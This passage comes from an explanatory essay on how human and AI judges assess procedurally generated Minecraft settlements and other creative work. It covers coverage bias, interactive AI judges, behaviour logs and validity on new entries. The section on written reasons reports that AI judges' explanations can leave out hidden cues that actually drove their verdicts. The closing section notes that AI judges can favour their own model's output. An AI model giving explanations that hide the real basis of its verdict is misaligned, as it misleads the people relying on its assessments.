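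| First half | Second half | Patient judge | Impatient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The impatient judge gives a settlement worth 5 an average score of 4.5. Because the judge stops looking after a bad start but not after a good one, later parts can lower a high early score but can't raise a low one. Adding more impatient judges doesn't help, because their scores also average 4.5. A settlement worth 5 everywhere would still score 5, so the bias lowers the scores of entrants whose settlements are uneven or have their best features later on.

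Leaving early is sometimes reasonable. If a river with no bridge cuts off the rest of the town, the judge has learned something important about the town's functionality. The bias arises when the judge assumes an unseen half of the town is like the rest.

*Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-built websites, uses a procedure that could limit this problem. Its AI judge gives provisional scores based on a screenshot and other evidence it can collect without interacting with the site, then uses the site and revises those scores. GDMC's judges could also record a first score after a fixed period of a few minutes. In the example, these first scores would average 5, because every judge would give one before deciding whether to leave. They would be noisier than scores from full visits, but comparing them with the final scores would show how often a longer visit changes a judge's score.

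### Unseen range of a generator

GDMC's judges usually see each program's work on three maps, but in 2021 they saw it on two. Tristan Smith, a judge, pointed out that judging on so few maps discourages variety. If a program chooses each map's centrepiece at random from two options, such as a quarry and a monorail, the chance that the judges see only one of them across three maps is one in four. With two maps, it is one in two. An entrant who spends weeks on a second centrepiece may therefore get no credit for it, and has more reason to polish a single design that works everywhere.

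Judges can miss rare failures for the same reason. A program that fails on one map in ten has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of producing three maps without a failure, but only a 12 per cent chance of producing 20. Hervé and Salge ran old generators up to 20 times each and saw crashes that three maps would probably not have revealed.

Because all the judges see the same maps, measuring their agreement can't detect this gap, and adding more judges can't close it. The low cost of AI judges would help here if they see enough of each settlement.

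### What AI judges receive

An AI judge often sees only the material its developer has prepared. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this preparation matters for 3D objects made from written descriptions. People inspected 1,006 objects for nine defects, such as missing parts or blurred surfaces. They could rotate each object and zoom in, but the AI judges received a single image containing several fixed views of it.

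The researchers varied three parts of the set-up:

- the cameras, with one arrangement of six views and two of fourteen
- the type of image, with seven options, including colour pictures, maps of depth, and combinations of the two
- the instructions, with four levels of detail

These choices combine into 3 × 7 × 4 = 84 designs. Testing all of them (a full factorial design) shows whether the best choice of camera depends on the model or the instructions. Eight models made about 5.4 million yes-or-no decisions across the designs. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with people using the Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to yes-or-no answers.

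The choice of model mattered most. For shape defects, the best and worst models differed by about 0.17, and the best and worst camera arrangements by only about 0.02. Fourteen views were no better than six, perhaps because six already show most of what matters on the outside of a small object, or because the models struggled with fourteen small pictures in one image. The result may not extend to settlements, because views from outside can't show the interior of a closed house, however many there are.

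Removing colour reduced the judge's agreement with the human raters. The raters had seen the objects in colour, so a judge without colour lacked evidence they had used. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that colour may have helped partly for that reason, and not because it is essential for spotting defects.

Judges of video usually see only some of the frames. Zheng and colleagues' Minecraft judge saw every 30th frame, so an event lasting ten frames had a one-in-three chance of being seen. To test the effect of seeing more frames, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, recorded an AI agent playing pairs of browser games and trained reward models to predict which game people preferred. The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of frames the models received from the start of each recording.

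| Frames | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4% |
| 4 | 67.8% |
| 26 | 69.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few frames. Giving the models a sharper screenshot instead made almost no difference, which suggests that seeing the game in motion mattered more than image detail.

Length limits can also remove part of a work, and a developer who doesn't check may not notice. Chi and colleagues' main reward models could take up to 32,768 tokens (small pieces of text or image) for each website. Code alone reached the limit for 10 per cent of the websites, and code with a recording reached it for 60 per cent. The software kept the pictures whole, which left less room for code. Adding a recording can therefore show a judge more of how a website behaves but less of its code.

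### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A judge can overlook a flaw because it never saw the evidence or because it misread what it saw. The chance of catching the flaw is

P(caught) = P(seen) × P(recognised if seen)

If a judge sees 60 per cent of the broken bridges in a set of settlements and recognises half of those as broken, it catches 30 per cent of the total. Showing it every bridge would raise this to 50 per cent. Catching more would require a better judge or clearer instructions.

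Zhao and colleagues' results may reflect both missing evidence and misreading. The defects that people had marked as major should be the easiest to see, but the twelve AI judges in a later part of the study found only 43 per cent of them on average, compared with 36 per cent of all defects of the same types. Misreading probably explains some of these failures, but the researchers did not separate it from missing evidence. They could do so by showing people the same six views and checking whether they missed the same defects, which would mean the views did not show them clearly enough, or still found them, which would mean the judges had misread the views.

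The two problems are easier to tell apart when a judge can answer that it has too little evidence. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allowed this answer in a test of AI characters in a life-simulation game. When assessing a character's memory, the paper's new judge reached a verdict in 85 per cent of cases but agreed with people in only 33 per cent, so it was often wrong even when it treated the evidence as sufficient. For conflicts between characters, the same judge always reached a verdict and agreed with people 96 per cent of the time.

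GDMC could add a "not seen" option to its scoring form. A judge who never went inside a building could then leave its interior unscored instead of guessing, although the organisers would have to decide how to combine incomplete scores.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Some AI judges can look for evidence themselves. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, contrast them with judges that receive a fixed set of material. They define an "Agent-as-a-Judge" as one that builds its verdict through explicit checks and uses the results. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. In outline, the process is as follows:

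1. The judge starts with the work and any instructions.
2. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file.
3. It adds the result to what it already knows.
4. It repeats these steps until it stops, and bases its verdict on what it has found.

Asking a model for the same overall score ten times doesn't make it this kind of judge, and neither does giving ten copies of it different personalities. A judge that runs a fixed list of tests can qualify, so the name doesn't mean that a judge explores freely. You et al. compared five such judges on existing preference benchmarks and found uneven gains.

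Ryu and colleagues show most clearly how gathering evidence can help. Their judge plays a member of a simulated family and creates the situations it needs. To test whether a character keeps promises, for example, it might ask for a coffee and watch whether the character fetches one. They compared it with two judges that used the same model and scoring rules but could only examine records of earlier play.

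| Judge | Reached a verdict | Agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a record of play | 56% | 33% |
| Searches the record | 54% | 40% |
| Creates situations | 92% | 70% |

Agreement was 30 points higher for the judge that created situations than for the one that searched the record, but "insufficient evidence" counted as a wrong answer. Dividing agreement by the share of cases with a verdict gives a rough accuracy on those cases of 76 per cent for the judge that created situations and 74 per cent for the one that searched. Almost all of the gain therefore seems to have come from better coverage. The judge that only read the record had a rough accuracy of 59 per cent, so it was also worse at using the evidence it had.

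An active judge can reveal the answer it is testing for. If it warns a child that a knife is dangerous, it can no longer test whether the parent would have done so. Ryu and colleagues use a separate check to reject such attempts. A judge can also damage the buildings it visits. Tommy Thompson smashed houses apart during his live GDMC session, so each judge needs a fresh copy of the settlement.

Chi and colleagues compared static and interactive judging of websites and games. They used 6,858 pairs of applications, each pair with one user's vote. An AI agent explored each application for up to 30 actions, and Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the vote.

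| Evidence | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording of use | 69.1% |

Using the application added 1.5 points to the gain from a screenshot. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not gain significantly from either the screenshot or the application. The researchers suspect that it relies heavily on code and makes poor use of pictures. Across their judges and reward models, the average gain from using the application rather than a screenshot was largest for simulations, at 2.8 points, and games, at 1.7. The voters' coverage also varied. Their median time between receiving the finished websites and voting was just over three minutes, and the researchers had excluded anyone who took under one minute or over ten.

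Interaction helped more with definite faults. In a separate test on games, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified 63 per cent of broken features from code alone and 71 per cent when it could play the games. It correctly identified over 90 per cent of working features either way.

Agreement also depends on how well the work is explored. When Chi and colleagues replaced their recordings of games with ones made by a weaker agent, agreement fell by about three points. Their mid-sized reward model then did worse than a similar model that had seen only code, though part of the drop may have come from training it on the better recordings. They also cite an earlier study, *WebDevJudge*, in which an exploring agent did worse than the best static judges because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its tests. However, *PerceptUI* (2026) found that every judge that saw only screenshots had low agreement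 with people on the *WebDevJudge* websites.

*GameAnything* tests whether independent play improves on a demonstration by the AI agent that built the game. Its evaluator first replays actions submitted by that agent. A separate playtester then explores for up to 40 actions or 30 minutes, partly to find out whether a player could discover the new content in normal play. On 40 games, the full evaluator's scores correlated at 0.87 with people's, and it ranked six game-building models exactly as people did. *GameAnything* reports the same correlation for a lighter version without the playtest and the final review of the evidence. The playtest and review made the scores more accurate, mainly by correcting a tendency to score too low, but raising all the scores by nearly the same amount has little effect on a ranking.

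AI judges that play games can agree with people on specific requirements almost as often as people agree with one another. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, a judge that played 200 games agreed with people on 87.9 per cent of requirements, with a kappa of 0.66, while people agreed with one another on 91.4 per cent, with a kappa of 0.68. Overall quality is harder to judge. *WebGameBench* (2026) found that its judge matched people on whether a game was usable 85 per cent of the time, but on only half of the games when it had to choose between excellent, usable and unusable. The judge rated twelve games as usable that people had rated as excellent. An AI judge that explored GDMC's settlements might therefore be good at finding blocked doors, but less good at telling a pleasant town from a memorable one.

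### Remedies

The organisers could lead every judge along the same fixed route. This would remove differences in coverage, but all the judges would miss whatever lay off the route, so agreement could rise while the scores became less valid. A route that suits a walled town may also miss an underground city. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) describes the same trade-off in game testing. A fixed series of inputs gives comparable evidence but can't respond to what happens in the game, so the benchmark also uses a program that chooses each input based on the game's current state.

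A set time for each settlement would stop judges from leaving early because of a poor first impression. But it wouldn't equalize coverage, because ten minutes is too long for two huts on an island and too short for a city. The 2020 contest had 11 entries on three maps, so ten minutes per settlement would take each judge five and a half hours. A minimum time would be fairer to large settlements than a fixed one, but it wouldn't ensure that judges used the time to explore.

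Thawonmas proposed that each team submit a video summarising its settlement on each map, which judges could use to decide what to explore. He also suggested that people attending the contest's conference could vote based on the videos if they had no conflict of interest. The videos would help judges find hidden halls and take little time to watch, but entrants would leave out flaws such as a bridge that leads nowhere. People who voted from the videos alone would also be judging the camera work, so a small student team might lose to one with a better video editor. Cook suggested a separate contest for programs that photograph settlements. Using one such program to photograph every entry could give judges a more neutral guide.

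**Teleport points.** Entrants could instead list a few locations for judges to jump to and explore. Good filming would no longer give an entrant an advantage, but judges would miss the journey, which is part of what they assess. A hall that no visitor could find on foot should lose points for functionality, and Cook wrote that his best experiences came from exploring at eye level, as houses appeared and disappeared around hillsides. Judges could explore freely first, record a score, and then use the teleport points before giving a final score. If the organisers added some random locations to the list, judges would also see places the entrant had not chosen.

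If eight judges in the example each visited five random sites, the chance that at least one would find the hall is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 per cent. But on average only two would find it, so the hall would have little effect on the panel's mean score. The judges could share a list of what they found, without their scores, then return to the settlement and score it again. Their second scores would not be fully independent, and adding judges would still not correct the bias from leaving early.

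**Statistical adjustment.** A researcher with a record of each judge's coverage could estimate how much short visits lower the scores and correct for it. The correction works if visit length is unrelated to what the judge thinks of the settlement, but it can fail badly otherwise. In the earlier example, the impatient judge's short visits all end in a score of 3, while the long ones average 6. Adding three points to every short visit would give the settlement an average of 6, although its true quality is 5. To avoid this, organisers could assign long and short visits at random, so that any average difference in scores would come from visit length.

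None of these measures would show judges more of what a generator can do. To do that, Smith suggested letting each entrant choose a location on a fourth map once judging had begun, to show either the program's best work or something unlike its other settlements. Judges could then add or deduct points. This would reward variety, but because entrants would choose the location themselves, the fourth settlement would be weak evidence of how the program usually performs. The public vote he also suggested would sample the program's range more fairly, but voters would examine each settlement less closely.

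## Records of how judges behave

A behaviour log records what a judge looked at and did, in what order and for how long. Ruck Thawonmas hoped such logs would help researchers identify reliable judges and build AI judges, but later experiments suggest the logs are more useful for measuring coverage.

### What to record

GDMC's judges move through a world, so the core of their log is their position and direction of view, recorded several times a second. A program can use these to work out which sites a judge saw, in what order, how long the judge stayed at each (the dwell time), and which ones the judge revisited. For a story or a web page, scroll position serves the same purpose. The log should also record whether the judge walked or flew, which blocks the judge broke, and when the judge entered or changed each score.

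For an AI judge, the log should hold everything a researcher needs to run the judgment again.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Providers update their models, and temperature affects how often a verdict repeats |
| Full prompt, including the scale | Rewording it can change the score |
| Order of the works | Some judges favour the first work or the second |
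| Evidence supplied | A judge that received six outside views has not seen any interiors |
| Tool calls and their results | They show which parts of the work the judge explored |
| Raw output | The software that extracts the score can misread it |

The next table is an invented log, in summary form, of a ten-minute visit to a settlement with eight sites.

| Time | Place | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
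| 0:00–0:40 | Above the town | Flew over it |
| 0:40–2:10 | Market | Walked around |
| 2:10–2:50 | Road | Walked |
| 2:50–5:20 | Hall | Explored the interior |
| 5:20–5:50 | Road | Walked |
| 5:50–6:35 | Farm | Walked around |
| 6:35–6:55 | Road | Walked |
| 6:55–7:55 | Market | Came back for another look |
| 7:55–8:05 | Watchtower | Walked past the entrance |
| 8:05–10:00 | Road | Stood still |
| 10:00 | Road | Entered scores of 4, 6, 5 and 5 |

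The judge reached four of the eight sites, so coverage is 50 per cent. If only visits of at least 15 seconds count, the watchtower drops out and coverage falls to 38 per cent. The organisers should therefore set the minimum before they look at anyone's log.

The judge spent 150 seconds at the market over two visits, 150 in the hall, 45 at the farm and 10 at the watchtower. The total is 355 seconds, an average of 89 per site. Dividing the whole ten minutes by four would give 150 seconds, which is too high because it includes travel and 115 seconds when the judge stood still. The judge may have been writing comments or answering the phone while standing still.

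### Imitating a particular judge

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested directly whether logs help an AI judge reproduce one person's verdicts. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies. In one task, annotators chose the more helpful reply, and in the other, they chose the more harmless one. They could answer "neutral" in both. Each task had 21 annotators, with ten people doing both, and everyone judged 100 pairs per task, for 4,200 judgments in all.

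The annotators first judged normally while the website logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. They then watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had decided. Later, an AI judge received a few of one person's past verdicts as examples and predicted that person's verdicts on 60 other pairs of replies. It first predicted whether the person would prefer one reply, and if so, it then predicted which one.

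The researchers varied three things, with four options for each:

- the information in each example: the verdict alone, the verdict with the log, the verdict with the spoken reasons, or all three
- the number of examples: one, two, four or eight
- the model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier

This 4 × 4 × 4 design gives 64 combinations and 161,280 predictions. The table shows how often the prediction matched the person's verdict, averaged over models and, where there were examples, over the number of examples.

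| Information | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (plain AI judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons helped the most. Adding the log lowered average accuracy on both tasks, whether or not the AI judge also had the reasons. The largest gain came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples and spoken reasons. It matched 58.1 per cent of verdicts on harmlessness, up 9.9 percentage points from the same model without examples, and 55.8 per cent on helpfulness, up 5.8 points.

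The gain of 9.9 is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many results. When He and colleagues corrected for the number of combinations they tested, only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness, and none of those on helpfulness, remained statistically significant. Part of the gain also has little to do with individual taste. People answered "neutral" 44 per cent of the time on harmlessness, while the plain AI judges did so at most 2.3 per cent of the time. A judge that never answers "neutral" can match at most 56 per cent of people's verdicts, so any examples that make it answer "neutral" more often could help.

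Predictions based on a person's own examples were better than predictions based on someone else's, by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness. This comparison was meant to isolate the personal part. But averaged over all 64 combinations, the method did not significantly beat the simple rule of always predicting each person's most common answer. The best combination would be eight or nine points ahead of that rule.

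The hardest judges to imitate were those who see things differently, and these are the ones an organiser would most like to imitate. When a person disagreed with the majority of the three annotators who had judged a pair, the AI judge predicted that person's answer 37 per cent of the time on harmlessness and 36 per cent on helpfulness. The researchers point out that a rule that follows the majority would never be right in these cases. However, a random choice among three answers would be right 33 per cent of the time. The researchers did not have anyone judge the same pairs again, so it is unclear how often the annotators would have given the same answers.

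The spoken reasons took much longer to collect than the judgments. A judgment took just under a minute on average, and logging it took no extra time. Explaining it took another 5.1 minutes for harmlessness and 4.6 for helpfulness. Over the whole study, judges spent about 66 hours judging and 341 hours explaining.

These results may not apply to settlements, where a log of what judges do could be more informative than it was for chat. In a chat comparison, judges all see the same short texts on one screen, so a log of their mouse movements reveals little that would explain a verdict. Two judges exploring a settlement can see almost entirely different things, and the log shows, for example, which of them found an underground hall.

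The form of the log matters too. He et al. gave the AI judge a list of individual events, such as each mouse movement with its coordinates and time, and they suggest that summaries might work better. For a settlement, a summary such as "visited four of eight sites and never went underground" would be easier to use than 12,000 positions from a ten-minute visit. GDMC could test this by having an AI judge predict each human judge's scores with and without the summary. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that person's average score.

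Collecting spoken reasons would take longer for settlements than for chat. In a contest the size of the 2020 one, replaying ten-minute visits would add another five and a half hours per judge. Judges who stream their sessions already explain themselves as they go, although talking may change how they judge. In the 2021 collection by Salge and colleagues, the entrant David Mason wrote that the interpretations he heard in one live session were very different from what he had expected, which he could not have learned from a log of positions.

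### Reading and re-reading

How people behave while judging could still indicate how reliable their judgments are, even if it doesn't help an AI judge imitate them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in how people read. They blurred all the text on the screen except where the reader pointed the mouse, and logged the mouse's path. Three hundred people each compared ten pairs of chatbot replies, with three people judging each of the 1,000 pairs. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

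The researchers turned each path into a few simple measures, most of which have an equivalent in a settlement.

| Measure | In reading | In a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of words under the mouse for at least 0.16 seconds | Share of sites visited for a minimum time |
| Return | Going back to the prompt or a reply after leaving it | Going back to a site |
| Loop | Going back and forth between the two replies | Going back and forth between two settlements |
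| Path length | Number of moves between sections | Number of moves between sites |
| Pace | Time per word | Time per site |

Readers returned to at least one section in 54 per cent of cases, most often in the reply they went on to choose. They skipped an average of 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. This resembles a GDMC judge leaving a disappointing settlement early. One cannot tell from the log whether readers rejected a reply because it started badly or stopped reading because they had already decided.

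People who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have looped between the replies, took slightly longer paths, and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Coverage was almost the same, at 58 per cent for those who agreed and 57 per cent for those who disagreed.

These differences are real but small. Path length differed by only 0.14 moves, about a seventh of its standard deviation, so it would be a very poor way to tell a reliable reader from an unreliable one. Part of the pattern may also come from the replies themselves, because even careful readers tend to hesitate and disagree when two replies are equally good. Mouse tracking also slows people down, and several participants in a pilot study complained about this.

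de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast reading as possibly low in quality. Their own averages point slightly the other way, since the readers who agreed were the faster ones. Extremely fast readers could still be careless, but an average can't show that.

### Runs of identical answers

A log can also show how a judge changes over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

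Over the same period, the students more often gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most. The researchers interpret this as "autopilot", or labelling without much thought.

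Some runs occur by chance, and their expected length depends on how common each label is. If labels come in random order and label *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of them, the average run length is about

1 / (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²)

In the final dataset, about 15 per cent of tweets were positive, 42 per cent negative and 43 per cent neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 labels. If a later batch were 10 per cent positive, 30 per cent negative and 60 per cent neutral, the expected run would be 1.9 even for an attentive student. To rule out the mix of labels as the cause of longer runs, a researcher could shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

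The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators work through each batch in the same period. But students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may have been in the same room. They could not see each other's labels on the screen, but timestamps can't show whether they talked. Most of the gaps of several days also came in the later batches, when the students had deadlines and may have been tired.

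GDMC's judges could tire in the same way, since each had to give 44 scores for the eleven entries in 2020. Giving each judge the entries in a different random order would stop fatigue from always affecting the same entrants. If the organisers logged that order, they could check whether scores become more alike, or visits shorter, towards the end.

### What the BASALT dataset leaves out

The closest existing resource to what Thawonmas wanted comes from BASALT, a contest run by the MineRL project, whose log format he had recommended. Entrants submit AI agents that attempt four Minecraft tasks with no computable score, such as making a beautiful waterfall or building a house that suits its village. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe the data in *BEDD* (2023).

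The dataset records players in great detail. It has 361 hours of people performing the tasks, with the picture on the screen and every key press and mouse movement 20 times a second. For the judges, who were 65 paid online workers, it has 3,049 comparisons. Each one records the following:

- the two players and the videos the judge watched
- which player was better overall, or a draw
- a written justification of at least 100 characters
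- answers to more specific questions, such as which player chose a better location
- the time the judge took

The judges watched pairs of videos and never entered the world themselves, so they could see behind a house only if the player in the video looked there. The record of each comparison also has no log of how the judge watched. If a judge finished in two minutes, a researcher can't tell whether the judge watched both videos or skipped to the end.

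GDMC could collect better records without much storage. The BASALT recordings of players take up about 1.8 gigabytes an hour, mostly because of the pictures. A log of the time and a judge's position and direction of view, recorded 20 times a second, would take up less than 2 megabytes an hour. Software could then use the log and a saved copy of the settlement to redraw what the judge saw, as long as the log also included changes such as fires and broken blocks.

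Milani and colleagues relied partly on other checks of their judges. Workers had to pass a short quiz about Minecraft, and the researchers excluded those whose answers were plainly unsuitable, such as workers who gave the same answer to every task. They also suggest looking at the scores of an agent that acts at random, which should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. GDMC could likewise include a deliberately bad settlement. A judge who gave it high marks would need to explain why, even after a long visit.

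### Time as a sign of quality

The BASALT organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, but judges took 5.1 minutes on average, and individual times varied widely. The estimate may have been too high, so the shorter times don't necessarily mean that most judges rushed.

Recordings of players show that completion times can be misleading. One attempt to find a cave ended in under two seconds, probably because the player pressed the wrong key. Another ended in under three seconds because the player had found a cave. In the waterfall task, some players finished building and then stared at the result for three minutes until time ran out. With only the completion times, a researcher would treat the first two players alike and might think the others had spent the whole time building carefully.

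The Setswana study found no relation between speed and agreement on individual tweets. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement hardly changed, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

A fast judge may be an expert who knows where to look, and a slow one may be distracted. Even if careless judges tend to be faster, excluding all fast judges can remove more careful judges than careless ones. Suppose 10 of 100 judges are careless, and 8 of those 10 finish in under five minutes, as do 18 of the 90 careful judges. Excluding these 26 fast judges would remove most of the careless ones, but also 18 careful ones.

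Judges may also change their behaviour once they know that the organisers score it. If longer visits count as better, a judge can leave the game running while doing something else. When timing visits, He and colleagues removed pauses of more than 30 seconds, but a judge could get around this by moving the mouse occasionally. Coverage is harder to fake because the judge has to go to each site, although running past a site would still count unless visits have a minimum length. A log is therefore more trustworthy if it doesn't affect the judge's standing.

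Organisers can still use the log to measure coverage and ask judges to return to sites they missed. They can look for fatigue by comparing a judge's later visits with the same judge's earlier ones, which avoids treating naturally fast people as careless. They can also replay visits when judges disagree about facts. There is little support in any of these studies for excluding judges because they are fast or hesitate.

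### Written reasons

An AI judge's log often includes a written explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers gave models hidden cues to an answer. The models often used the cues without mentioning them in their explanations, and newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned them. Similarly, a judge could prefer a settlement because it was shown first, but give a convincing explanation based on its rooftops.

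Asking judges for explanations can still be useful. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. Writing an explanation can therefore affect the verdict, even if the explanation leaves out some of the verdict's causes.

A developer can test a stated reason by changing the work. If an AI judge's explanation attributes a town's low score to a broken bridge, the developer can repair the bridge and have the judge score the town again several times. If the score stays the same, the bridge was probably not the reason. People's explanations may also differ from their real reasons, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have partly rationalised their decisions when they watched the replays. The test is harder to run on people because they remember the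 first version.

### Privacy

Detailed records of behaviour can reveal who someone is. De Langis and colleagues warn of this risk with mouse tracking, and they obtained consent and anonymised their data before analysing it. Anonymity is harder in GDMC because the panel is small and some of its members are well known. If a judge streamed a visit on YouTube, anyone could match the video to the anonymised log of that visit. The log might then show that a respected expert spent 40 seconds on an entry that took a student months to build.

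The organisers could ask judges for consent before the contest and let them decline without losing their place on the panel. They could also keep the raw logs private and publish only a summary for each settlement, such as how many judges entered each building. Entrants would still learn that nobody had found their underground hall, but researchers would lose the individual routes that Thawonmas wanted them to have. Even a summary might influence future entries. If it showed that most judges go to the tallest building first, entrants would have a good reason to put their best work there and neglect the rest of the town.

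## Validity when the judge meets new work

An AI judge is useful to a contest only if it works on entries that nobody has scored yet. Organisers who use one in place of a panel rely on an argument like this:

1. The judge's verdicts matched people's on earlier works.
2. The new works are similar enough to the earlier ones for the match to hold.
3. The judge's ranking of the new works can therefore stand in for the ranking people would give.

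A judge's agreement with human rankings on earlier works may overstate how well it will rank new ones. If a developer tries many judges on the same works and keeps the best, part of that judge's success is luck. The earlier works may also have varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank.

New works may be closer to each other in quality, have an unfamiliar style, or come from a generator trained to get high scores from this judge. The audience can change too. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes conflicting findings about AI stories. Critics ranked the writer Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's, while average readers rated a small language model above average human writers. A judge that matches one group may not match the other.

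A judge that agrees with people on most new works can still rank the generators wrongly if its errors all favour one generator. If people disagree enough with one another, there may be no clear human ranking for the judge to reproduce.

### A judge of psychological depth

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a judge on stories unlike those used to select it. The judge scores five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, how strongly a story provokes emotion, and narrative complexity. The researchers started with 97 older stories by Reddit users and language models from 2023. Five people had rated these stories from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside a fifth as examples for the prompts and compared six set-ups of three open models on the rest. No set-up was best for every quality, so they used the best one for each. This ensemble had a Spearman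 correlation of 0.644 with the average human ratings.

That figure is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because they chose the set-ups and measured the correlation on the same stories.

The ensemble then scored 60 new pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read all the pairs without knowing which model had written which story, and they had to choose a winner from each pair.

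| Models compared | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
| All | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

These figures come from the November version of the study. The September version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gave the ensemble's correlation as 0.646. Its 95 per cent intervals for GPT-5 were 52.6 to 69.5 per cent at automatic effort and 55.9 to 72.7 per cent at high effort, so readers seemed to have a modest but real preference for GPT-5. The November intervals are wider and all three include 50 per cent, so the readers may have had no overall preference in any of the comparisons.

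The students barely agreed, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. The September version contrasted this with an alpha of about 0.72 for the older stories, which would be a large drop. The November version replaced that comparison with intraclass correlations. The average of five people's ratings had a reliability of 0.60 for the older stories and about 0.27 for the new ones. For one person's ratings, the figures were 0.24 and 0.08, so people had agreed only weakly about the older stories too.

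### Whether the judge was wrong

The judge's 98.3 per cent is a share of pairs, whereas the readers' 55.2 per cent is a share of votes, so the two figures measure different things. If 55 per cent of all readers preferred the reasoning model's story in each of the 60 pairs, a judge that always picked the more popular story would choose that model all 60 times. The judge may therefore have been right to favour GPT-5, although its verdicts did not show how divided readers were.

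The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of a mistake. The judge agreed with the students' majority on only 6 of the 20. However, if the students' majorities were essentially random, a judge would do this badly about 6 per cent of the time. In one pair, all seven students preferred DeepSeek-V3's story, but the judge preferred R1's.

The researchers argue that the students disagreed because they valued different things, and cite three unanimous pairs as evidence that readers agreed when the difference was clear. This is weak evidence, because seven people choosing at random would be unanimous on about one pair in 60. The differences between students are stronger evidence. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80 per cent of pairs, and another in only 37 per cent. Someone choosing at random would almost never reach 80 per cent over 60 pairs, so at least part of the disagreement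 reflects taste. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show how much of the rest was noise.

If tastes differ this much, even a judge that always picks the majority's favourite misses most of what an organiser would want to know. But the disagreement may be mostly noise, in which case the students' votes are a poor standard for testing any judge. The students' average scores for the five qualities had a mean reliability of 0.33, which would limit even a noiseless judge to a correlation of about 0.57 with those scores.

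The judge may have been responding partly to sentence length. Across the 120 stories, its engagement scores correlated at −0.70 with average sentence length, so stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. The students also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the judge. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek results, because the two models' sentences were almost equally long. A researcher could test whether sentence length affects the score directly by splitting the long sentences in a story and having the judge score it again.

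The study is small, with 20 story prompts, one story per model for each comparison, and seven readers from one university. For a single pair of models, it could reliably detect only a preference of about 63 per cent or more, even before allowing for differences between readers. The judge rated each story separately on five qualities, while the students compared two stories and also gave an overall preference. This difference in the task may explain some of the mismatch.

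### Self-preference

None of the models in that ensemble had written the new stories, so self-preference can't explain their verdicts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists self-preference as a known bias of AI judges. A test on past entries can miss this bias if none of them came from the judge's own model. An entrant who builds next year's generator on that model could then gain an unfair advantage.

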